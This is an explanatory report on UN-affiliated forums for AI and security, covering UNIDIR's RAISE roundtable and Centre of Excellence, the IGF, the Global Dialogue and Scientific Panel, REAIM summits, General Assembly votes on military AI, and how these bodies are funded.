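# UN-affiliated forums on AI and security: what they contribute, where they fall short and how they are funded

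## What these forums are and what they are allowed to do

The United Nations hosts several forums in which governments discuss the security risks of artificial intelligence (AI) with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Diplomats call this format multistakeholder. None of the forums can oblige a state or a company to do anything. They hold meetings, publish research and pass ideas to the diplomats who have authority to negotiate.

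Four institutions do most of this work: the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), and two newer bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. "AI security" here covers four dangers: AI in weapons and the systems that command them, cyber operations, misuse by armed groups, and loss of human control over AI systems. Computer scientists often use the term more narrowly to mean protecting AI systems against attack.

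### Origins and legal bases

UNIDIR is the oldest of them. It grew out of the General Assembly's 1978 special session on disarmament, and a United Nations history dates its founding to 1980, at first within the UN's training institute. The Assembly made it autonomous in 1982. Its statute is annexed to General Assembly resolution 39/148 H, *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (1984), which passed by 141 votes to 1 with 3 abstentions. According to UNIDIR, a board of trustees reviews the institute's work plan and budget, and the UN Secretary-General appoints the Director after consulting the board. The Director reports to the General Assembly each year. Under this general mandate, UNIDIR launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) with Microsoft in March 2024, and in June 2026 it opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security as the umbrella for its AI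 work.

The IGF dates from the 2005 Tunis Agenda, the closing text of the *World Summit on the Information Society* held by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. In paragraph 72, governments asked the Secretary-General to convene a new forum to discuss internet policy. Under paragraph 77, the IGF has no oversight function, replaces no existing institution and takes no part in running the internet. Its mandate was temporary and was renewed in 2010 and 2015, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. In December 2025, member states made the IGF a permanent UN forum in paragraph 99 of General Assembly resolution 80/173 (*Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*).

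In the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, UN member states decided to create the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel but left the details for later. They adopted the Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The UN General Assembly set out the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

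The Panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They write one summary report a year, and shorter thematic briefs if they see a need. The Dialogue meets annually for up to two days alongside an existing UN event. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, and its next session is in New York in May 2027. Neither body has permanent status, which the IGF now has. The Assembly may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

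### Treaties, resolutions and dialogues

A treaty binds the states that join it. The 1969 Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its name. The textbook chapter *Conclusion and Entry into Force of Treaties* explains that agreements are not treaties if states do not intend them to have legal effect. The Global Digital Compact sounds like a treaty, but it is part of a General Assembly resolution, so states had nothing to ratify.

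Treaty talks on AI weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), an arms control treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a deal. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that in November 2026 the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding.

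A General Assembly resolution is easier to obtain. It needs a majority, or two thirds on important questions, and no state has a veto. But it does not legally bind states, because Articles 10 and 11 of the United Nations Charter let the Assembly make only recommendations to members, including on disarmament. This is true even when a resolution is worded as a demand. In December 2025 the Assembly "demanded" that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: France, Israel (which has never confirmed its arsenal), North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The resolution does not legally bind them or the 118 states that voted for it.

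Inside the UN, though, a resolution has force. The Assembly approves the organisation's budget and can create new bodies. In resolution 79/325, it requested that the Secretary-General run an open call for Panel members, and the Secretary-General had to comply. It also encouraged states and companies to help fund the Panel and the Dialogue, but they can decline.

Only the Security Council can impose obligations on all member states. It has held meetings on AI, but its members appear far from agreement. At a session in September 2026, the United States rejected global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

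A dialogue asks still less of states than a resolution does. Nobody votes on a text, and the usual product is a summary or a set of proceedings. UNIDIR, the IGF, the Global Dialogue and the Panel all belong at this end of the scale, though their permissions differ in ways that matter later:

- UNIDIR can recommend policies, with the standing of a research institute.
- The IGF may make recommendations "where appropriate", under the Tunis Agenda.
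- The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a risk and the evidence on possible responses, but it cannot tell governments which response to adopt.
- The Global Dialogue comes nearest to negotiation. The co-chairs of its 2027 session must consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Compact.

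### Who deals with military AI

The UN has never handled AI as a single subject. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation who worked on the Compact negotiations, described its separate efforts in an interview with Mark Leon Goldberg. A UN human rights investigator raised autonomous weapons in 2013, arms control diplomats took up the issue under the CCW the following year, and UNESCO produced ethical principles for AI in 2021. The Compact came later and excluded military uses.

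Negotiators added that exclusion during drafting and made it stricter over time. Paragraph 4 of the second revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* set out the Compact's goals without mentioning military matters. The United Nations' third revision (2024) added the words "in the non-military domain".

The same thing happened a year later with resolution 79/325. In the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the non-military phrase described only the Compact, so a reader could have argued that the Panel was free to study military AI. Negotiators applied the limit to the resolution itself in the third revision, and in the fourth, of 17 July 2025, they extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The Assembly adopted that version. Although the limit appears only in the preamble, it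 explicitly covers the activities of both bodies, so it is hard to see how either could take up military AI openly.

The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), covers only military AI, which resolution 79/325 excludes. It came from the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. The resolution lists the risks of an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and proliferation to non-state actors. It also asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, because a CCW expert group already deals with those.

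The CCW covers autonomous weapons, and the First Committee covers military AI more broadly, including AI that helps commanders choose targets or forms part of a nuclear command system. UNIDIR supports both with research and meetings. Some governments also run a series of summits outside the UN, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

States still treat civilian and military AI separately. In November 2026 another Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI that also excludes military applications, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

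This arrangement sorts AI by purpose, which is a problem because the same technology often serves several. If a hospital and an air force licensed the same general-purpose model, diplomats would discuss the hospital's use under resolution 79/325 and the air force's under resolution 79/239. Of the four dangers that make up AI security, only weapons and command systems fall clearly on the military side. Resolution 79/239 covers misuse by armed groups as proliferation, but the tools may well be commercial products, whose safety is a topic for the Global Dialogue. Both resolutions address loss of control, 79/239 as human control over the use of force and 79/325 as "robust human oversight" of AI systems.

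States discussed cyber operations from 2021 to 2025 in a separate working group on the security of information technology, which UNIDIR supported, according to the *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026). The IGF's mandate also includes the security and stability of the internet. None of these arrangements has the same diplomats discuss all four dangers.

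### What "neutral" means in practice

The organisers of these forums consider neutrality very important. In the Tunis Agenda, governments described the IGF as a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process". UNIDIR, on its *RAISE* web page, calls the roundtable "neutral, trusted and independent". Neutrality is easier to assess when divided into four practical matters.

| Body | Who convenes it | Who chooses the topics | Who takes part | Who issues the result |
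|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE | UNIDIR, with Microsoft as launch partner | The members, who agreed six themes | Members from industry, academia, civil society and government | UNIDIR |
| IGF | The UN Secretary-General | An advisory group drawn from all stakeholder groups | Governments and all other stakeholders | The Forum, as published proceedings |
| Global Dialogue | The General Assembly | Two co-chairs | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" | The two co-chairs, as a summary |
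| Scientific Panel | The General Assembly, which appoints members from the Secretary-General's list | The Panel, within its terms of reference | 40 experts | The Panel |

No participating government or company signs the result in any of the four forums. This makes it easier for rivals to attend, since nobody leaves with a commitment. UNIDIR says explicitly that taking part in RAISE implies no particular position on security and defence, and some members have chosen to stay off the public list. The listed members include researchers from Chinese and Russian institutions and officials from the defence ministries of Kenya and Singapore. Two of the 26 work for Microsoft, which helped to launch the roundtable. "Neutral" therefore cannot mean free of interested parties, although Microsoft's presence does not show that it steers the discussion.

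With the newer bodies, the Assembly instead tried to balance interests. Each Dialogue has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. For the first session, the United Nations (2026) named Estonia's Rein Tammsaar and El Salvador's Egriselda López. No more than two Panel members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

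This balance has limits. The co-chairs choose the main topics, but states had removed military AI from the list before any co-chair took office. Attendance is formally open, but delegates have to travel to Geneva or New York, and the Assembly left travel support for developing countries to donors. Procedural safeguards also do not guarantee acceptance. The United States voted against appointing the Panel's members in February 2026, as CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN* reports, although two of the 40 are from American universities.

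### Output, uptake and effect

Since these bodies cannot bind anyone, their value depends on what other people do with their work. It helps to separate three stages.

A forum's output is what it produces, such as events and publications. UNIDIR counted 175 events and 132 publications across all its subjects in 2025. These figures are easy to collect, but they measure only activity.

Uptake means that negotiators, officials or companies use the output. UNIDIR says its research on the growing use of small armed uncrewed vessels at sea led to a proposal to widen the UN Register of Conventional Arms, in which states report their arms transfers. This counts as uptake whether or not the proposal succeeded, because someone in a formal process used the finding.

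Effect means that behaviour changes as a result. One example is Somalia, which used a UNIDIR method to assess how well its authorities manage weapons and ammunition, and drew on the findings for its national strategy. UNIDIR states that better management helps keep weapons away from criminal and terrorist groups, but its report does not measure this. The example also comes from conventional arms, where UNIDIR has had years to build relationships with governments, while its AI work is much newer.

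### The basic terms of funding

Assessed contributions are the shares of the UN regular budget that member states must pay under Article 17 of the Charter. A state that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly. Voluntary contributions are those that a state, company or foundation chooses to give and may stop giving. Earmarked contributions are voluntary contributions that the donor has restricted, either tightly to a named project or softly to a broader programme.

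UNIDIR receives a fixed grant from the regular budget, called a subvention, which covers two senior posts and a few briefings and events. Almost everything else depends on voluntary money. When member states made the IGF permanent, they promised it "appropriate staffing and resources" and invited the Secretary-General to propose a sustainable way to fund it. They promised less to the newer Panel and Dialogue, which the Secretariat must support from existing resources under resolution 79/325. Donors may add voluntary contributions as long as these are public. Resolution 79/239 likewise leaves the UN's awareness-raising on military AI to voluntary contributions, so states could support either resolution without agreeing to pay more.

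## How UNIDIR's roundtable became a permanent centre

RAISE started in March 2024, when UNIDIR and Microsoft brought experts on AI and defence to the Bellagio Center on Lake Como, Italy. The UNIDIR programme behind that meeting now runs a Centre of Excellence with its own Forum, which institutions around the world can ask to join. Several of the Centre's current projects began as ideas from the Bellagio meeting, and some of those ideas are still only plans.

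### From a private meeting to a published brief

Most participants at Bellagio came from companies and research institutions, along with what UNIDIR (2024) called "select government representatives". Their tasks were to review how AI was already used in security and defence and to choose topics on which UNIDIR should develop guidance. They concentrated on military AI because governments were preparing for a REAIM summit in Seoul that September. UNIDIR planned to extend RAISE to wider security questions later.

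UNIDIR staff ran the discussion, and the participants settled on six priority themes. Two of the institute's researchers then wrote a policy brief, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024), which sets out the themes and adds recommendations under each. The brief does not attribute views to individuals, and Afina and Persi Paoli alone are responsible for its content. Readers therefore cannot tell which recommendations the whole group supported, or whether anyone objected.

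The group met again in Seoul on 4–6 September 2024, just before the summit. UNIDIR's *The Second Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE)* (2024) lists three agenda items: reviewing current approaches to AI in defence, applying the six themes to real uses, and planning RAISE's work for the coming months. UNIDIR and Microsoft then hosted a session on the themes at the summit.

RAISE has also held open discussions. Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* summarises one at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, where Afina moderated a panel of speakers from universities, industry, humanitarian organisations, the military and the judiciary.

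### Who the members are

UNIDIR's web page for RAISE gives an email address for people who want to contribute or offer support, but no procedure for joining, selection criteria or length of term. UNIDIR therefore appears to choose the members itself.

Of the 26 people on the public list, 13 are researchers, mostly at universities and think tanks. Six work for companies, two of them at Microsoft and one each at Fujitsu's defence business, Hitachi America and two small British firms, Cassi AI and Advai. Three are officials from the Dutch foreign ministry and the defence ministries of Kenya and Singapore. The others are two UNIDIR staff members, a UN human rights officer and an adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross.

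Some of the researchers are closer to governments than this count suggests. The Russian member works at the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, and one of the two Chinese members is at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Another member works at the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, part of the US Department of Defense. People with links to the three largest military powers can therefore talk to each other at RAISE, although none of them officially represents a government. The list includes no ministry official from any of the five permanent members of the Security Council.

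These contacts have continued outside the roundtable. UNIDIR (2026) reports that its staff met with a centre at Beijing's Tsinghua University during the REAIM summit in February 2026, building on their work together in RAISE. The centre runs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Xiao Qian, one of the centre's deputy directors, is a RAISE member.

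The most obvious gaps in the list are among companies. It includes Microsoft but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or any Chinese technology company. It also has no large American or European arms manufacturers and no investors. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons are missing too, although the Red Cross has long called for new rules on them. The list has one institution from Latin America and none from the Arab states. Members who prefer to stay unlisted may fill some of these gaps, but outsiders cannot check.

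### What the six themes ask for

The policy brief contains 30 recommendations. The table gives the problem behind each theme and the main proposals.

| Theme | Problem | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | States use the same terms in different ways | A regularly updated lexicon and a classification of risks; a study of where states agree and disagree; lasting support for expert meetings |
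| Trust-building | States distrust each other, the technology, and the people who build and use it | Incentives to follow rules; "red lines" based on evidence; guidance that turns law into technical requirements; ways to verify compliance; joint exercises |
| The human element | Terms such as "meaningful human control" have no agreed definition | Studies of where people influence a system and how much control the law requires; budgets that cover human oversight; a global network of scientists to develop affordable safety tools; training |
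| Data practices | Biased or unsuitable data can lead to wrong decisions about targets | A study of current practice; a clear division of duties between states and suppliers; verifiable standards; repeated legal and human rights reviews |
| Life-cycle management | Risks arise at every stage from design to disposal | Published policies; guidelines for buying AI; training for states and companies; shared procedures for retiring old systems |
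| Destabilization | AI may fuel arms races, spread to hostile groups or worsen disinformation | A study of causes and responses; safeguards on technology transfer that still allow fair access; norms or a treaty; a platform for tracking new risks |

UNIDIR took responsibility for three recommendations, all under the knowledge base: the lexicon, the classification of risks, and the study of agreement and disagreement. Most of the others are addressed to broad groups such as "states" or "industry" and have no deadline, which makes it hard to tell later whether anyone followed them.

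Life-cycle management is the most concrete theme. Suppose that a company builds a system to pick out armed people in drone footage.

At the design stage, the developer chooses the training data and decides which legal limits to build in. Afina and Persi Paoli accept that this takes time and money, but argue that irresponsible suppliers may lose customers because states have their own legal obligations. The argument depends on states checking what they buy, which is one reason the brief also calls for procurement guidelines. These would set out what buyer and seller can expect of each other, including support after the sale.

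The armed force then has to connect the system to older equipment without exposing either to attack, and it needs a backup in case the system fails. Afina and Persi Paoli expect this to be harder with off-the-shelf products and open-source AI.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to review whether a new weapon would break international law. One review may not be enough for AI, because further training can change how a system behaves. A system that passed its review for one region could also misidentify people in another, where a man with a rifle may be a herder protecting animals rather than a fighter. The brief therefore recommends repeating the review throughout the system's life.

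Disposal has received the least attention. An army might sell an old system to a buyer who would misuse it, or to one who does not know how earlier use has shaped the system's behaviour. Afina and Persi Paoli recommend agreed procedures for identifying systems near the end of their life, export controls where needed, and openness with buyers about past use.

UNIDIR has since studied how to decommission military AI, and in February 2026 it published *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, which covers procurement and incident handling. UNIDIR says the report includes data on which assurances states consider most important when buying different kinds of military AI. The data could help suppliers understand what their customers want, but they do not show whether any army has changed how it buys.

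### The Global Conferences

UNIDIR opened the discussion to a much larger audience with its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, held in Geneva on 27–28 March 2025. More than 500 people attended in person and about 6,000 online, the highest attendance at any UNIDIR event until then. Researchers of 53 nationalities submitted more than 245 abstracts, according to UNIDIR.

The programme mostly followed the six RAISE themes. Afina and Mannsperger (2026), in *Benchmark I*, describe four national approaches that speakers presented:

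- **The Netherlands** began with logistics and business operations, where its data are in the best order. It found that managing data takes about 80 per cent of the effort needed to get an AI system working.
- **The United Arab Emirates** prefers to develop technology jointly with foreign partners, because it believes that buying a finished product and adding safeguards later does not create a responsible culture. It cited its satellite programme with South Korea.
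- **Singapore** criticised training for officials that covers only the risks of military AI. It wants states to learn enough to judge the benefits and risks for themselves.
- **China** described a lack of trust between the major AI powers as the central problem. It blamed this partly on export controls, which it sees as an attempt to contain its development.

The companies were sometimes blunt about the technology. Maigné's *AI's 'Oppenheimer Moment'* quotes David Sully, the head of Advai, as saying "We see these systems fail all the time". Arnaud Valli of Comand AI warned that developers could lose touch with battlefield conditions, and Microsoft's Michael Karimian urged companies to share what they learn. The conference reached many more people than the roundtable, but some of its prominent speakers had links to RAISE. Karimian and Pak Shun Ng, who presented Singapore's approach, are members,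 as is a colleague of Sully's.

UNIDIR published *Benchmark I*, its written account of the conference, in June 2026, about 15 months after the event. Submissions to the UN Secretary-General on military AI were due a few weeks after the conference. Participants could draw on what they had heard, but the written account came too late for people who relied on it. UNIDIR intended the publication mainly as a starting point for the next conference.

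The second conference took place on 18–19 June 2026, again in Geneva and online. UNIDIR organised it under the RAISE name, with Microsoft as a co-sponsor, but replaced the six themes with four tracks: how AI systems work, how armed forces and others apply them, what different groups want, and what rules might follow (UNIDIR, 2026). Topics included cyber threats, deepfakes in conflict and human oversight of automated systems. The programme also included investors and regional perspectives from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean. UNIDIR added demonstrations and interactive roundtables to the panels and posters.

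### What the Centre of Excellence adds

UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on 17 June 2026, the day before the second conference. Swiss and Pakistani diplomats spoke about the Centre's role at a briefing that morning. According to UNIDIR (2026), participants at the briefing could express interest in joining the Centre's Forum or supporting its work. Switzerland's State Secretary, Alexandre Fasel, was due to speak at UNIDIR's launch reception that evening. The Swiss government plans to host an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and UNIDIR will help with it.

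Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's Director, gave the main reason for the Centre in *A new home for AI governance* (UNIDIR, 2026): many people already work on AI governance, but the military, human rights and development communities often work separately. Geiss wants better coordination among them, not a single set of rules for all. Giacomo Persi Paoli, then head of UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, added that civilian developers have useful experience with testing and risk management that rarely reaches defence officials.

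The Centre conducts research, holds dialogues (especially with industry) and offers practical help such as training, guidance on national strategies and a lexicon. Its early research priorities include AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and links between AI and biosecurity. UNIDIR manages the Centre with advice from an advisory council, while the Forum is open to a wider group for consultation.

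Much of this existed before the Centre did. UNIDIR lists eight people on the Centre's team below the Director, and all eight belong to the Security and Technology Programme, which also produced the RAISE brief. UNIDIR had already drafted guidelines for states writing a strategy on AI in defence. It also has an annual fellowship on AI for women diplomats, which drew more than 250 applications from 90 states in 2025.

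Another existing project is the AI Policy Portal, a website where governments and researchers can compare national policies on AI. UNIDIR hopes that this openness will build confidence between states. A group of outside specialists, the UNIDIR Expert Network on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, helps with the data. The AI portal and a similar one on cyber policy together had more than 60,000 views from over 55,000 users in 2025. With so few views per user, most visitors probably came once for a specific piece of information. One visit might be enough for a diplomat checking another country's policy, but it is not clear from the figures who the visitors were.

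The Centre mainly adds a common name, a structure for taking advice and a promise to continue. UNIDIR calls it permanent, but unlike the IGF, it has no General Assembly resolution making it so, and it still needs donors.

### The Forum and the fate of RAISE

UNIDIR launched the Forum in New York on 22 October 2026, with Switzerland and Pakistan as partners. Governments, companies, international organisations, universities and civil society groups can take part. According to the news site Arab48, they join as institutions after submitting an expression of interest. RAISE instead lists individuals, whose contacts and experience may leave with them when they change jobs. An institution can send a replacement, who then has to build trust again.

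It is less clear what the Forum will do. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, noted that Geiss was "vague on exactly what the initiative will do". Accounts also differ on how the Forum relates to the Centre's projects. WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, presented the industry framework, the lexicon and the work on armed groups as the Forum's three areas of work. The Egyptian outlet El Balad described them as separate initiatives the Centre was launching the same week. Members would have much more to do under the first arrangement, since they would presumably help write the texts.

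WAM also called the Forum the first and only one of its kind in the UN system, which is true only in a narrow sense. RAISE had brought companies, researchers and officials together on the same subject since 2024, and REAIM has done so outside the UN since 2023. The Forum is new mainly because it is a standing body that institutions can join.

UNIDIR has not said publicly whether RAISE will merge with the Forum. The conference in June 2026 still used the RAISE name, and UNIDIR cites RAISE as one of the foundations of its industry framework. But the Centre now covers all of UNIDIR's work on AI, and it presented its new projects in October under its own name. UNIDIR therefore has four overlapping groups of outside advisers on AI: the RAISE members, the expert network, the advisory council and the Forum. It will need to explain how they differ if the Centre is to reduce fragmentation.

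### The voluntary framework for industry

UNIDIR is developing a framework of guidelines for companies that work on military AI, together with the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR). In February 2026 it announced that it had launched the framework at the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, but it had launched only the process of writing it. On the project's page, *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, UNIDIR still calls the framework "proposed" and describes its contents in the future tense. In October, Geiss was still speaking of developing it.

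Governments, regional organisations, researchers and civil society, as well as companies, take part in the drafting. UNIDIR names Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as contributors, while others have asked to stay anonymous. All three named contributors have people on the RAISE list, as does OHCHR, so the project seems to have grown out of the roundtable's network.

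UNIDIR has tried to reach beyond that network. Before the February launch, it held a closed meeting with companies at the summit, under a rule that let participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it. They discussed how their products could be misused, where testing falls short and whether a framework would be useful. In October UNIDIR planned consultations with defence companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors. Berliner Zeitung's *KI im Krieg* reports that the guidelines will draw on international law and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard for how companies should prevent and address harm.

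For now, the guidelines do not oblige companies to do anything, and a company that contributes to them does not have to follow or even endorse them. UNIDIR has said that the guidelines will cover design, data, testing and support after delivery. A company that chose to follow them might therefore have to record where its training data came from, test a product in the conditions where soldiers will use it, and fix problems after the sale. It could stop following them at any time, and UNIDIR has not described any way to check compliance.

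Government contracts could give the guidelines more force. UNIDIR wants them to show governments what responsible procurement looks like. If a defence ministry copied them into a contract, the supplier would be legally bound to follow them, even though the framework itself would stay voluntary. For a company that sells mainly to armed forces, this would matter much more than a public pledge. It would also give companies a strong reason to influence the drafting, and those that take part now may end up writing rules for competitors that stayed away.

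### The AI security lexicon

In the 2024 brief, Afina and Persi Paoli promised the lexicon as a "living" document that UNIDIR would keep up to date. In June 2026, Persi Paoli again named it as one of the Centre's planned products. According to El Balad, UNIDIR was due to start the project on 23 October 2026, more than two years after the promise. UNIDIR will lead the work but has not named the other contributors.

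The purpose is to record how different states understand terms such as "autonomy", "safety" and "security". A single definition for each is unlikely to be the aim, although Berliner Zeitung called it a uniform list of terms. In the 2024 brief, Afina and Persi Paoli treated universal definitions as unattainable and warned that endless argument over them could delay progress.

The differences can have practical consequences. Dutch warships carry a gun system called Goalkeeper, which can target incoming missiles largely on its own. A Dutch official explained at the 2025 conference that it runs on an optimisation algorithm and does not use AI. Goalkeeper might therefore fall under a rule on "autonomous weapons" but not under one on "AI weapons". Translation creates further problems. Chinese, for example, commonly uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". Singapore told the same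 conference that inconsistent terms were already an obstacle to agreeing norms.

UNIDIR has done this kind of reference work before, having published a lexicon for outer space security in 2023. The *Lexicon* from the RRU Centre for International Law, at an Indian university, already records the meanings that states give to key terms in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons. The UN's disarmament office held a webinar on the same problem in May 2026, which Richard (2026) summarised in *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI*. UNIDIR's version would be more useful if it covered the military and security uses of AI that the Indian lexicon leaves out.

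A lexicon can clear up misunderstandings, but some disagreements over words are deliberate. The RRU Centre notes that different interpretations often reflect states' positions and strategic preferences. A government that wants to keep a particular weapon may choose a definition of "autonomous" that excludes it, and will not change that definition because of a UNIDIR lexicon. Negotiators could still use the lexicon to see the disagreement earlier. It would not bind companies, but they could use it to make contracts and technical documents clearer.

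### Misuse by armed groups

The third project deals with how armed groups, terrorists and criminal networks use AI. UNIDIR raised the subject at a side event in New York in October 2025. In its announcement, *Artificial intelligence proliferation* (2025), the institute argued that earlier discussions had focused on such groups obtaining autonomous weapons and paid too little attention to other forms of AI. A group could benefit from AI without such weapons if, for example, a commercial chatbot helped it write software or plan an attack.

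UNIDIR and the UN Institute for Training and Research (UNITAR) are analysing armed groups' use of AI. Geiss said in October 2026 that early findings showed armed groups already using AI to plan and carry out operations and to organise supplies. UNIDIR has not yet published figures on how common this is or how much difference AI makes to them.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a group in the Houthi-controlled north of Yemen had tried to use its AI model Claude to develop advanced weapons, according to ČT24's *Nedopusťme, aby stroje rozhodovaly o zabíjení lidí, zní z OSN*. The group used Anthropic's coding tool in place of software engineers while trying to build guidance and control systems for drones and missiles.

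AI companies can see how people use their services, so they may notice this kind of misuse before governments or UN researchers do. UNIDIR's project would benefit from their information, but Anthropic is not on the public RAISE list, and UNIDIR has not named any AI company as a partner in this work or said what it would ask companies to do. It could invite them to share reports of misuse, as Anthropic did here, but it cannot require them to. If a group downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, the company that made the model has no record of that use.

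## How expert talks feed into negotiations on military AI

An idea from a UNIDIR meeting usually reaches an adopted text in several steps. UNIDIR publishes a brief, diplomats read it before a summit or hear it presented at a side event, and a few governments then draft a resolution and seek votes. On military AI, those governments are mainly the Netherlands and South Korea. They hosted the first two REAIM summits, lead the General Assembly's resolutions on the subject, and help fund the UNIDIR programme that runs RAISE. Ideas can therefore move quickly from meetings to resolutions, but it is hard to tell who gave an idea to whom.

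### From the RAISE brief to the Seoul summit

The Netherlands started REAIM to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and to include companies, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The first summit took place in The Hague in February 2023 and the second in Seoul on 9–10 September 2024. Any state could attend except Russia, which the organisers excluded because of its invasion of Ukraine.

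Afina and Persi Paoli wrote UNIDIR's RAISE brief to support preparations for the Seoul summit. UNIDIR also published *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024), which analysed a series of regional consultations for the summit's audience. South Korea and Microsoft backed both the summit and the RAISE roundtable. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the summit's non-binding plan of action.

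Six weeks later, UNIDIR held a RAISE side event in New York while the First Committee was in session. UNIDIR's *The roundtable for AI, security and ethics* (2024) lists Michael Karimian of Microsoft, an official from Kenya's defence ministry and Kim van der Sluis of the Dutch mission to the UN among the speakers. The Dutch and South Korean governments were then leading the first draft resolution on military AI in the committee. The event gave RAISE direct access to people handling the text, but that alone is not evidence that the wording changed as a result.

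### The General Assembly's resolutions

The First Committee voted by a very large majority for the draft that became resolution 79/239. In June 2025 the Secretary-General published the resulting report on states' views and on existing and proposed norms. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in the yearbook of the Swedish research institute SIPRI, describes it as the first report on military AI by a Secretary-General.

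In May 2025, UNIDIR researchers Afina and Persi Paoli discussed the new resolution in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy note for a Dutch think tank. In July, UNIDIR published *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025), a "road map" for future policy with almost the same title as the resolution, so it was available to diplomats when they began work on the second resolution that autumn.

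The second resolution, 80/58 of December 2025, provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva on the Secretary-General's report.

| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239, in the First Committee (2024) | 165–2–6 | North Korea, Russia | Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Syria |
| 80/58, in the full Assembly (2025) | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |

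The 2024 figures come from the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, and the 2025 figures come from the UN's account of the Assembly's vote.

The vote totals barely changed, but the United States, which had voted for the 2024 text, voted against the new one a year later. Its delegation said that the new text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The only new commitment was a three-day meeting with no power to decide anything, so the United States seems to have objected to the UN handling the subject at all. Just Security reports that it also described a UN role in AI's future as a violation of national sovereignty.

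China voted for the 2025 resolution. Russia voted against both but continued to take part in the meetings that followed.

### The A Coruña summit

REAIM held its third meeting in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and fewer governments endorsed the outcome than before. Of the 85 countries present, 35 endorsed a list of 20 principles, according to UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*, which relays a Reuters report. They included Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States and China declined, and the American refusal was the bigger change because China had not endorsed the Seoul document either.

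The principles were not legally binding. States affirmed that humans remain responsible for weapons that use AI and encouraged clear chains of command. They also supported risk assessments, thorough testing and training for personnel. They would share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security".

Some delegates attributed the low number of signatories to tension between the United States and its European allies, which they said had made governments reluctant to sign joint texts. Afina, who advised the organisers for UNIDIR, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more specific policies than before. If Afina is right, expert advice can lead fewer governments to sign a text, because the detail that makes it useful to a defence ministry also gives other governments a reason not to sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans,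 said that no government wants to restrict itself while its rivals move ahead.

UNIDIR prepared for this summit too, holding consultations in Europe, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East in 2025. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reports on them. South Korea and Spain, the hosts of the second and third summits, paid for the study. Such consultations let governments with few AI specialists comment before a summit, while the text can still be changed. The two countries with the most advanced AI still did not sign this summit's text.

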